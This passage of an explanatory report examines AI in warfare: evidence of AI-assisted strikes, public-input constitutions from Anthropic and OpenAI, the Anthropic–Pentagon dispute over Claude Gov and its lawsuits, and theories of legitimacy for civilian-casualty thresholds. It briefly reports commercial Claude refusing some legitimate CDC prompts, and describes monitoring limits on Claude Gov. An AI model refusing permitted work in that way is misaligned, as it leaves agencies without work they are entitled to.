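Survivors also don't speak for everyone living through a war. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty while it fought Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Ukraine's Unlawful Suspension of the Mine Ban* (2025), signed by 77 organisations, condemned the decision as contrary to the treaty and to the pleas of mine victims. Residents of a Ukrainian village with a Russian unit nearby might still want the mines, although they would also have to live with them afterwards.

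### Proving that AI was involved

Someone who survives a strike may know which aircraft carried it out but not whether a program such as Lavender had put a neighbour's name on a list. Mines leave fragments and recognisable injuries, and unexploded cluster bomblets can lie in a field for years, but a missile leaves the same crater whether or not software helped aim it. Evidence that software was used is in computer logs, which the attacking army controls and usually classifies.

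Samaro says most information about AI in Gaza has come from Israeli whistleblowers and Western journalists. Palestinians can describe what happened to them, but they depend on people inside the attacking state to explain how AI was used.

Autonomous weapons can be hard to identify, even though the machine itself reaches the target. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relied on a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, who disclosed a test from two years earlier in which drones had orders to destroy anything in a given area. Yet in August 2026, two months after that article, Al-Monitor (2026) cited experts who said there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. Relatives of the dead soldiers are unlikely to have known more than these experts.

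This makes it difficult for victims to organise as mine survivors did. They may not know they have anything in common, and an official can dismiss their testimony by saying a human made the decision. If a treaty came early enough, there would also be few victims to hear from, as with the ban on blinding lasers. Survivors of ordinary drone strikes and people who have lived under AI surveillance could speak in their place, since much of what they describe would be the same.

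US compensation for nuclear testing offers a partial answer to the problem of proof. Because cancer patients can rarely show that fallout caused their disease, Congress agreed in 1990 to compensate people who had lived in certain areas downwind of the Nevada test site and later developed certain cancers, without making them prove the cause. A government could likewise publish the dates and areas in which it used targeting software, and treat every strike within them as AI-assisted unless its own records showed otherwise. It would first have to admit using the software, which could take years. Congress passed its law 28 years after the last atmospheric test in Nevada.

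## How AI companies gather public views for the rules their models follow

Developers train a language model to behave in certain ways before it reaches a military system. A few AI companies have asked members of the public to help choose those behaviors, so people can influence a model without going through a government. The exercises published so far have dealt with chatbots. Companies and officials set the limits on military use in contracts they negotiate among themselves.

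### From public votes to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tests ways for the public to steer technology, to turn public input into principles for a model to follow. Their training method uses a written list of principles called a "constitution". The model produces pairs of answers, an AI system judges which answer better fits a principle, and the developer trains the model to favor answers like the one chosen. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they wrote a constitution from public votes.

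1. **Recruiting people.** A survey company found 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. It could not match them on race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had attracted more spam.
2. **Collecting statements and votes.** Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
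3. **Finding broad support.** Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. The researchers ranked these by a consensus score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. **Writing the document.** They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result was 75 principles.
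5. **Training.** They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for its commercial models. In 2024, however, it added a principle on disability rights from the exercise.

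Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains 75 principles, none of which mentions war, weapons or surveillance. The nearest ones favour responses that invade privacy least, condone violence least or are least likely to injure a human being. A targeting system could hardly follow the last of these. The invitation asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and nobody asked participants whether they wanted that principle to apply to targeting systems.

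At least one proposal, "The AI should report illegal activity", was close to the subject of security AI. The moderators removed it because chatbots at the time could not report anything. Today's models can send messages and use other software, so a new exercise would have to let people vote on that proposal.

### How the consensus score works

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by comparing how they voted. In Anthropic's experiment it found two. For each statement, it then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree:

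*p* = (agree votes + 1) / (total votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate, and a group with no votes on a statement gets an estimate of 1/2. The statement's score is the product of these estimates across all groups. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, multiplying the estimates lets even one small group that is united against a statement keep the statement's score low. Under simple majority voting, a large group could ignore the small one.

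Suppose 98 people vote in each of two groups. If 89 agree in the first and 79 in the second, the estimates are 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723 in Anthropic's experiment. If only 9 of 98 people agree in a third group, its estimate is 0.10 and the score falls to 0.072.

A group that nobody recruited can't lower the score, because it contributes no factor to the product. Leaving the group out has the same effect as multiplying by 1, so the score is the same as if everyone in it had voted and agreed.

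Recruiting a few of them might not change much. Suppose ten people from a conflict zone join the two original groups, and all ten reject the statement. If Polis identifies them as a separate group, their estimate is 1/12 and the score drops from 0.72 to 0.06. If it adds them to the first group of 98, that group's estimate falls only from 0.90 to 0.82, and the score to about 0.65. Polis forms its groups from votes on every statement, so ten people who differ from everyone else about weapons but agree with them that chatbots should be honest and polite could easily end up in a larger group.

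### OpenAI's Model Spec and newer surveys

OpenAI also began with the American public. In June 2023, it ran a pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project to rank people's concerns about AI, according to OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. Its main consultation since then has been about the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

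OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but did not review the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches involved political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

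OpenAI used a researcher and an AI system to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the AI system missed. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or wrong in principle. They were less willing to change the rules that override others. They also considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as the possibility that a looser rule would make mass manipulation easier.

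OpenAI consulted the participants but did not give them a share in the decision. It acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with them. Its summary includes no results on military or surveillance uses. A few participants seem to have been originally from Iran, Syria or Ukraine, but OpenAI does not list any of these among the countries where participants lived.

Anthropic (2026) has since questioned far more people, although it has not said that it will use their answers to train a model. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over online in November and December 2025. Surveillance was among their most common fears about AI, and 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating the technology. Anthropic asked how large a role the government should have in eight areas, including national security, where Democrats and Republicans were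 only three points apart.

The published survey results include nothing on weapons or on what armed forces may do with Claude, although Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon about those issues while YouGov was collecting answers. Only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and only 20 percent trusted the federal government, compared with 43 percent who trusted independent experts.

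Anthropic plans to extend the survey beyond the United States. It has already had an AI interviewer question 81,000 Claude users around the world. But a study of users leaves out many of the people an army might use Claude to find. For example, Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, so Iranians living under the American air campaign could not have taken part as ordinary customers.

### Which rules military models follow

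A company's public rules may not apply to the models it supplies to armed forces. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described the first version as covering ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for developers. A later version adds a few commitments for all deployments, including one against mass surveillance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledged that some specialised models did not fully fit it.

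*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes how the commercial version of Claude differs from Claude Gov. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General-purpose | Tailored to national security work |
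| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy in January 2026 | Longer list of restrictions | Allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

Government agencies want tailored models partly because commercial ones can refuse their prompts. In 2025, for example, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

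The Pentagon's usage policy always kept two restrictions, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare and a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The court called both "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer broke the terms, Anthropic would probably find out only if someone told it.

Public input could therefore affect a military model mainly through training. If Anthropic trained Claude Gov on a principle from a public exercise, the model might refuse a request that the contract allowed. The people who voted for the principle would have no way of knowing if Anthropic left it out.

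### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

For more than a year, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security problem. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

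Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. This objection was to current models, so better ones might resolve it. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

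In the 9 January 2026 strategy memorandum discussed earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, the Pentagon would either treat Claude as a danger to national security and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

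Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

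OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. An amendment a few days later ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. These limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but the weapons limit depends partly on policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Amodei reportedly told staff that the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

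### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision against sabotage of national security systems, which Congress passed after concerns about global supply chains in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
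| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in one four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. By August the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. Lin also found no legal basis for ordering contractors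 to cut all ties with the company, but said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The judges in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. In their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, they said Anthropic was designated because it refused to allow the two uses. They still declined to suspend the designation, weighing the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

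Anthropic can win one case and lose the other because they involve different laws. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, since Lin found violations and the Washington majority found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

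Outsiders could submit written briefs to the appeals court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. It lists one brief supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. None of the filers appears to represent people in a country where American forces use AI.

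### Companies or elected governments

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should determine how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic.

Officials also worried that an officer might have to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either restriction. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain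 Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, which would mean it was defending its right to decide.

Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company saw itself as declining to supply Claude for two uses, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

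The government is right that it should decide how its forces fight, and it can refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, but that doesn't justify punishing the company through its other customers. The appeal to elected authority also has a gap, because "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law. No federal law bans autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can change the Pentagon's directive on them. Congress could set binding limits, as some voters suggested when Change Research polled them about the dispute. That would answer the complaint about unelected executives better than leaving the limits to one department.

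Anthropic's approach has a similar weakness, because a company that sets its own limits can also drop them. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations and based the two it kept on its own tests and values. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have asked the public what the limits should be, and pollsters asked only once the dispute was in the news.

The two conditions also protect different people. The condition on autonomous warfare would protect anyone an autonomous weapon might hit, whatever their nationality. It would not stop an officer from using Claude within Maven, as long as a person made the decision to strike.

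The surveillance condition covers only Americans. Collecting intelligence on foreigners is an ordinary part of the Pentagon's work, and few American customers would accept a contract that ruled it out. But Amodei's argument that AI has outrun the law on surveillance applies at least as strongly to an Iranian whose messages an American agency intercepts, because American law already protects foreigners abroad much less.

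## Whether rules set this way can claim legitimacy

Suppose an army uses a model that proposes strikes and estimates how many civilians each one would kill. If the estimate is below five, the officer using the model can approve the strike. Otherwise, the software refers it to a commander. Armies had thresholds like this before they had AI. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later said that a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians had to go to the defense secretary or the president.

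People can object to the number five because they think it lets too many civilians die or too many missile launchers escape. They can also object that whoever chose it had no right to choose for the officers who must follow it and the people who live near the targets. These objections are separate, since a general working alone could choose the best possible threshold and a group voting fairly could choose a terrible one. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, makes the same point about laws, which can be just and still lack democratic legitimacy if they are "the edicts of an enlightened autocrat".

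Legitimacy here means a right to make rules. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this right from a widespread belief that an institution has it. A poll can measure only the belief. If an institution has the right, people have a reason to follow its rules even when they would have written them differently.

That idea of legitimacy fits the officer, who should follow a lawful threshold whether or not it seems wise. It is harder to apply to a family living next door to a target, because nobody asks them to obey the threshold. Calling the threshold legitimate for them means claiming that they have some reason to accept the risk other than being unable to stop it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues that legitimacy is a relation, not a fixed property of a policy. On that view, the same threshold could be legitimate for the officer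 and not for the family.

### Consent between states

International law traditionally rests on the consent of states, and Benbaji and Statman, in *War by Agreement*, give that idea a moral basis. They start from rights that people have before any government exists, including the right to life. Citizens authorise the state to bargain for them abroad by living under their society's rules and accepting them, and the state may give up some of their rights in return for others. The bargain counts only if the parties actually accept it, it treats nobody unfairly, and it leaves everyone better off.

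The resulting laws of war forbid armies to aim at civilians but allow them to kill some incidentally while attacking a military target. A ban on all incidental killing would be impossible to keep, so it would put the rest of the agreement at risk. On this account, a family in Iran has already accepted, through its government, some danger from lawful strikes in exchange for a promise that no army will attack it deliberately. An army setting a threshold therefore need not consult anyone else, as long as the number stays within the law.

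The link between the family and its government is the weak point. One objection, raised in a review of *War by Agreement*, is that people can accept a ruler out of fear or habit, and that such acceptance is not enough to waive a right to life. A possible reply is that a ruler's decision binds citizens whenever decent people would have made the same one. But then a dictator's country would be bound by the laws of war whether or not the dictator signed them, because decent people would have signed, and the theory would no longer depend on the ruler's consent.

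In *Disagreement by War*, Ripstein (2022) doubts that any agreement between states could make an otherwise unjustified killing permissible. *Duels and War* points out that the theory treats war between decent states as the standard case, which does not describe the wars in Sudan or Gaza. Buchanan and Keohane add that a government that abuses its people has no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto.

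State consent is still worth having because it gives other governments grounds to complain when an army breaks a rule it has accepted, though it gives the family very little.

### Everyone affected, or everyone coerced

Under the all-affected principle, the family should have a say because the decision affects them, whatever their citizenship. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) says that many people like the principle for its simplicity.

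In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) explains why democracies have mostly limited the vote to people who live near one another. Neighbours tend to deal with one another often, deeply and on many subjects, so it made sense for them to decide things together. But distance was only a rough guide to who affects whom, and it has become a worse one. Goodin includes people affected by a state's wars among those who should have a say in its policies, though they would not vote on its schools or roads. A higher tier of government, with limited powers, would handle matters that cross borders.

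It is hard to say in advance whom the threshold would affect, because that depends on where the next war is and what number the voters choose. In an earlier article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin accepted the consequence that everyone a decision might possibly affect must be included, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world.

Including everyone would not necessarily protect the people most at risk. The United States has about 340 million people and Iran about 90 million, so if everyone in both countries voted on the threshold, Americans would cast 79 percent of the votes. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses whether people with more at stake should have more voting power. Each Iranian vote would have to count 3.8 times as much as an American one to give the two countries equal voting power, and a comparison of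 the actual risks might justify a much higher ratio.

Another scheme they discuss would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions. Iranians could then use much of their voting power on the threshold, while Americans saved theirs for trade or migration. Goodin warns that people would exaggerate if asked how much they had at stake, and prefers one vote each in a body that decides enough different issues for the stakes to even out. The stakes might not even out in a body that set only targeting rules.

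*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, notes that it can also exclude people. An American with no relative in the armed forces might have a weaker claim to vote on the threshold than a student in Tehran, and few American voters would accept that.

Abizadeh relies on a narrower principle, which gives a say to everyone over whom a state exercises coercive power. Coercion subjects one person to another's will, which limits autonomy even when it leaves people with plenty of good options. Democrats must therefore justify coercion to the people who face it, and those people must be able to take part in the process as free equals, rather than have others imagine what they would say. Abizadeh applies this to border control, which uses guards, dogs and fences on foreigners as well as citizens. The article does not discuss air strikes, but they are at least as clear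 a use of force as a border fence.

The choice of principle changes who gets a vote. A bombing campaign in Iran affects a Turkish town that takes in refugees but does not coerce it, so the town would get a vote under the all-affected principle but not under one based on coercion. The same is true of people whose photographs helped train the vision model. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating a related principle, which gives a say to everyone subject to a law, as part of the all-affected principle.

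Abizadeh allows that a body that included foreigners could delegate control of a border back to the state. By the same reasoning, an army could legitimately set its own threshold if the people it might bomb had a fair part in giving it that power.

*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a reply to this argument, would limit the duty to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. Palestinians who have to pass through the checkpoints in Hebron would probably qualify. Iranians under a 38-day air campaign might not, although the deaths it caused are permanent.

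### A standard for institutions without voters

No institution exists in which everyone affected or coerced could vote on a targeting rule. Buchanan and Keohane think global democracy is out of reach for now, so they propose a standard that bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) could meet without it. Adapted to the threshold, it would require roughly the following:

- Democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to the rule.
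- The rule does not lead to persistent violations of the least disputed human rights, which include physical security.
- No workable alternative, such as having a commander review every strike, would do much better.
- The army does what it says, so that a threshold of five does not become ten on a busy night.
- Outsiders have enough information to check all this and to argue for different standards.

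The last requirement matters most, because outsiders cannot judge the others without it. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car. The buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong with it.

An institution can also be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank answered mainly to its largest donors, and that accountability did little for the people living with its decisions. Similarly, the Pentagon answers to Congress, which answers to American voters. Buchanan and Keohane think democracies generally tend to disregard the interests of foreigners, and they look to human rights limits and independent outside groups to correct this.

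Buchanan and Keohane use a weaker standard of legitimacy than philosophers usually apply to states, partly because the institutions they discuss, such as the WTO, generally don't use force. An army should therefore have to meet a higher standard. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted their standard to places that have neither a strong government nor a democratic public, which is closer to conditions in many war zones.

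### Input, process and results

Scholars of the European Union have long asked how an institution can be legitimate when the people under it don't think of themselves as one people. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) describes how Scharpf divides the answer into input, or how far people take part in making rules, and output, or how well the rules solve problems. Schmidt adds the process in between, which should be efficient, transparent, accountable and open to organised groups. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* connects input and output with "responsive" and "responsible" government.

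Scharpf writes in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that democratic input can mean either the widest possible agreement among those affected or the preference of a majority. The UN talks on autonomous weapons use a version of each, with consensus in Geneva and majority votes in New York, but the participants are states rather than individuals.

Scharpf concluded that the EU should concentrate on results because it lacked the shared identity that input legitimacy requires. Two countries at war have even less in common, so an army could ask people to judge its threshold by whether it saves lives. But results can support a claim to legitimacy only if someone outside the army can count the dead, and the army holds most of the evidence. It makes the estimates, decides which strikes to investigate and keeps the computer logs.

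Judging the rules by their results also requires deciding whose results count. A high threshold might shorten a war and save soldiers on one side while killing more families on the other.

### Who would need a voice on the threshold

| Standard | Who would need a voice | Nearest existing route | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State consent | Governments | REAIM summits and UN exchanges on military AI | Neither can make binding rules, and the autonomous weapons talks do not cover strikes that an officer approves |
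| All-affected principle | Anyone who might live near a target, as well as soldiers, taxpayers and neighbouring countries | A world citizens' assembly with reserved seats | It is still a proposal |
| Coercion principle | Everyone on whom the army may use force | Surveys and testimony from war zones | The people who answer have no part in the decision |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Democratic governments, and outside groups able to challenge the rule | Parliamentary inquiries, lawsuits and investigations by groups such as Human Rights Watch | Armies usually classify the number and the error rates |
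| Input, process and results | Voters, organised groups, and people who can report what a strike did | National consultations and polls | Foreigners are mostly absent, and the army controls the evidence about results |

No route in the table gives the family a share in the decision. The coercion principle seems the best guide to who should have a share, because the threshold is a rule about using force on people. The standard for global institutions is more useful to an army that wants to strengthen its claim to legitimacy next year. The army could publish how it estimates deaths, let outsiders compare its estimates with the actual deaths, and respond to what they find.

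### Giving an enemy's public a say

Many people will think it absurd to let the other side help write an army's targeting rules during a war. Iranians could vote to refer every strike to a commander just to slow the campaign. If their government learned how many civilians trigger a referral, it could place that many around a missile launcher.

These are good reasons not to hold a vote in the middle of a war, but they are weaker against a rule that people discuss in peacetime and that applies to both armies. An Iranian who wanted a very low threshold for American aircraft would have to accept the same threshold for Iranian missiles. The exact threshold could stay secret.

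States have negotiated the laws of war with their enemies before. National liberation movements took part without a vote in the 1974–77 conference that updated the Geneva Conventions. One of them was the Palestine Liberation Organization, which was fighting Israel, also a participant. The resulting protocol applies the law of international war to struggles against colonial rule and foreign occupation. Israel voted against that clause, which is also part of the reason the United States has never ratified the protocol. Participants without a vote can therefore influence a treaty, but the treaty may lose the support of a major military power as a result.

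### People who cannot speak freely

Critics of inclusive AI ethics argue that it hides the differences between democracies and authoritarian states. Some comparisons of AI principles have counted Chinese government documents towards a global consensus without mentioning the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Both kinds of government may be able to sign a statement in favour of human control because they mean different things by it. For example, referring a strike to a commander protects civilians only if the commander can refuse. An officer in any army may have a legal duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, but disobeying is much more dangerous under some governments than others.

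The criticism applies mainly to treating a government's signature as its people's agreement, and is not a reason to ignore the people themselves. If democracies responded by consulting only their own citizens, they would exclude Iranian and Chinese people because of governments that many of them did not choose, even though a democracy's weapons might one day be used against them.

People who could go to prison for their answers are still hard to consult. An army that relies on exiles or confidential interviews should claim only that it has heard from some of the people at risk, not that they have consented to the rules.

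### Expertise and Himmelreich's objection

Choosing a threshold takes knowledge most people lack. The American campaign against Iran hit about 340 targets a day. If one strike in ten reached the threshold, a commander would have to review 34 a day, which at 20 minutes each would take over 11 hours. A very low threshold could therefore protect fewer people than a higher one if the commander had so many strikes to review that he or she simply approved them all.

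Averages can also mislead. If a building has a one-in-ten chance of containing 40 people and is otherwise empty, the expected number of deaths is four, so an officer could approve the strike without a referral.

An assembly would need experts to explain these problems, but residents also have expertise. A model using a pre-war census would not account for three displaced families who had moved into a ground-floor flat, or for the crowds on a street on market days. Consulting residents could improve the estimates as well as the army's claim to legitimacy.

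In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a broader case against participation. Himmelreich argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI does not meet a real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, and uses a lot of resources, which can itself cause injustice. Himmelreich also argues that it may be morally short-sighted and is not the right response to the injustices that led people to call for it.

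The point about resources applies to targeting rules, because a retired general has more time for workshops than someone living under bombardment. The first two points are less convincing here. A targeting model is part of how a state uses force, and if anything needs legitimation, the use of force does. People near the targets also have hardly any existing institutions that consultation could duplicate.

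Himmelreich would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For the threshold, this might mean requiring an inspector to tell the legislature about every change. That would be far cheaper than a world assembly and easier to combine with secrecy. It would help foreigners only if the inspector also had to investigate their complaints.

### Consultation as cover

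An army could also decide first and then consult people to make the decision look better. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that a good process cannot make up for poor participation or poor results, but a bad process can discredit both. If an army invited survivors of air strikes to comment on a threshold it had already programmed, it would gain no legitimacy and might lose some.

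Organisers can make it harder for an army to cite people's attendance as agreement by stating beforehand which options are still open and who will decide, and by answering the recommendations afterwards. If organisers won't do this, the people they invite may be right to stay away.

A government that announces its threshold without consulting anyone is more honest than one that stages a consultation, but it has no better claim to have set that threshold on other people's behalf.

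### Where fixed limits can replace consent

The law of war protects people whether or not anyone has consulted them. An army may not deliberately attack civilians, even if every voter on both sides approves. For rules like this one, a fixed limit is better than one that depends on consent. Even Goodin, who would extend the vote so widely, thinks some matters should not go to a vote at all.

The threshold is different because the law leaves the number open. The 1977 protocol prohibits attacks in which civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". One commander might draw the line at three deaths and another at 20, and both could argue they were within the law. The magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter identified by Lavender. The army replied that it does not carry out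 strikes when the expected harm is excessive, which restates the legal test without giving a number.

The attacker is the first to apply the proportionality test, using its own evidence, and a victim's family may never find out what military advantage the army expected. The law of war covers other harms less fully, such as months of surveillance or the use of someone's data to train a model. The Martens clause does not settle these cases, because it refers to the public conscience without specifying whose conscience counts.

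Fixed limits also have a legitimacy problem, because states wrote them. Much of Africa was under colonial rule when governments adopted the Geneva Conventions in 1949, although its independent states later joined. This is a weak objection to the ban on attacking civilians, which people can defend without appealing to who signed it, but a stronger one when an army says that a family has accepted a particular level of risk because the law permits it.

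### Fair alignment targets

If a developer trained the threshold into the model, it would become part of the model's alignment target. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), ask what would make such a target fair. They reject the common answers that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance and fail to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who may have very different values. Instead, they want developers to use principles that come from a fair process.

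A targeting model could do exactly what its commander wanted and still give the family living next to the target no reason to accept the result, so following the commander's intentions is not enough to make its use legitimate. Gabriel and Keeling, however, write about pluralistic societies, whose members disagree but have to live together. It is less clear what a fair process between enemies would look like.

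One possible route to legitimacy is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the veil with 2,508 people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped members of a group. Those who did not know their position were more likely to have it prioritize the worst-off member. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning how it would affect them.

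Researchers could apply the same method to the threshold. They could tell Americans and Iranians that they might turn out to be the officer, a soldier waiting for air support or a child in the building next door, and ask them to choose a number. The study would be cheap and would show whether the two groups disagreed as much as their governments do. Their answers would not amount to consent from the people at risk, because imagining a strike is very different from living near a target.

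The army might also keep the threshold as an adjustable setting instead of having the developer train it into the model. Under terms like those the Pentagon has for Claude Gov, a developer could run a fair process that settled on a threshold of five, and an officer with the right permissions could later raise it to 15 without the developer or the participants finding out.
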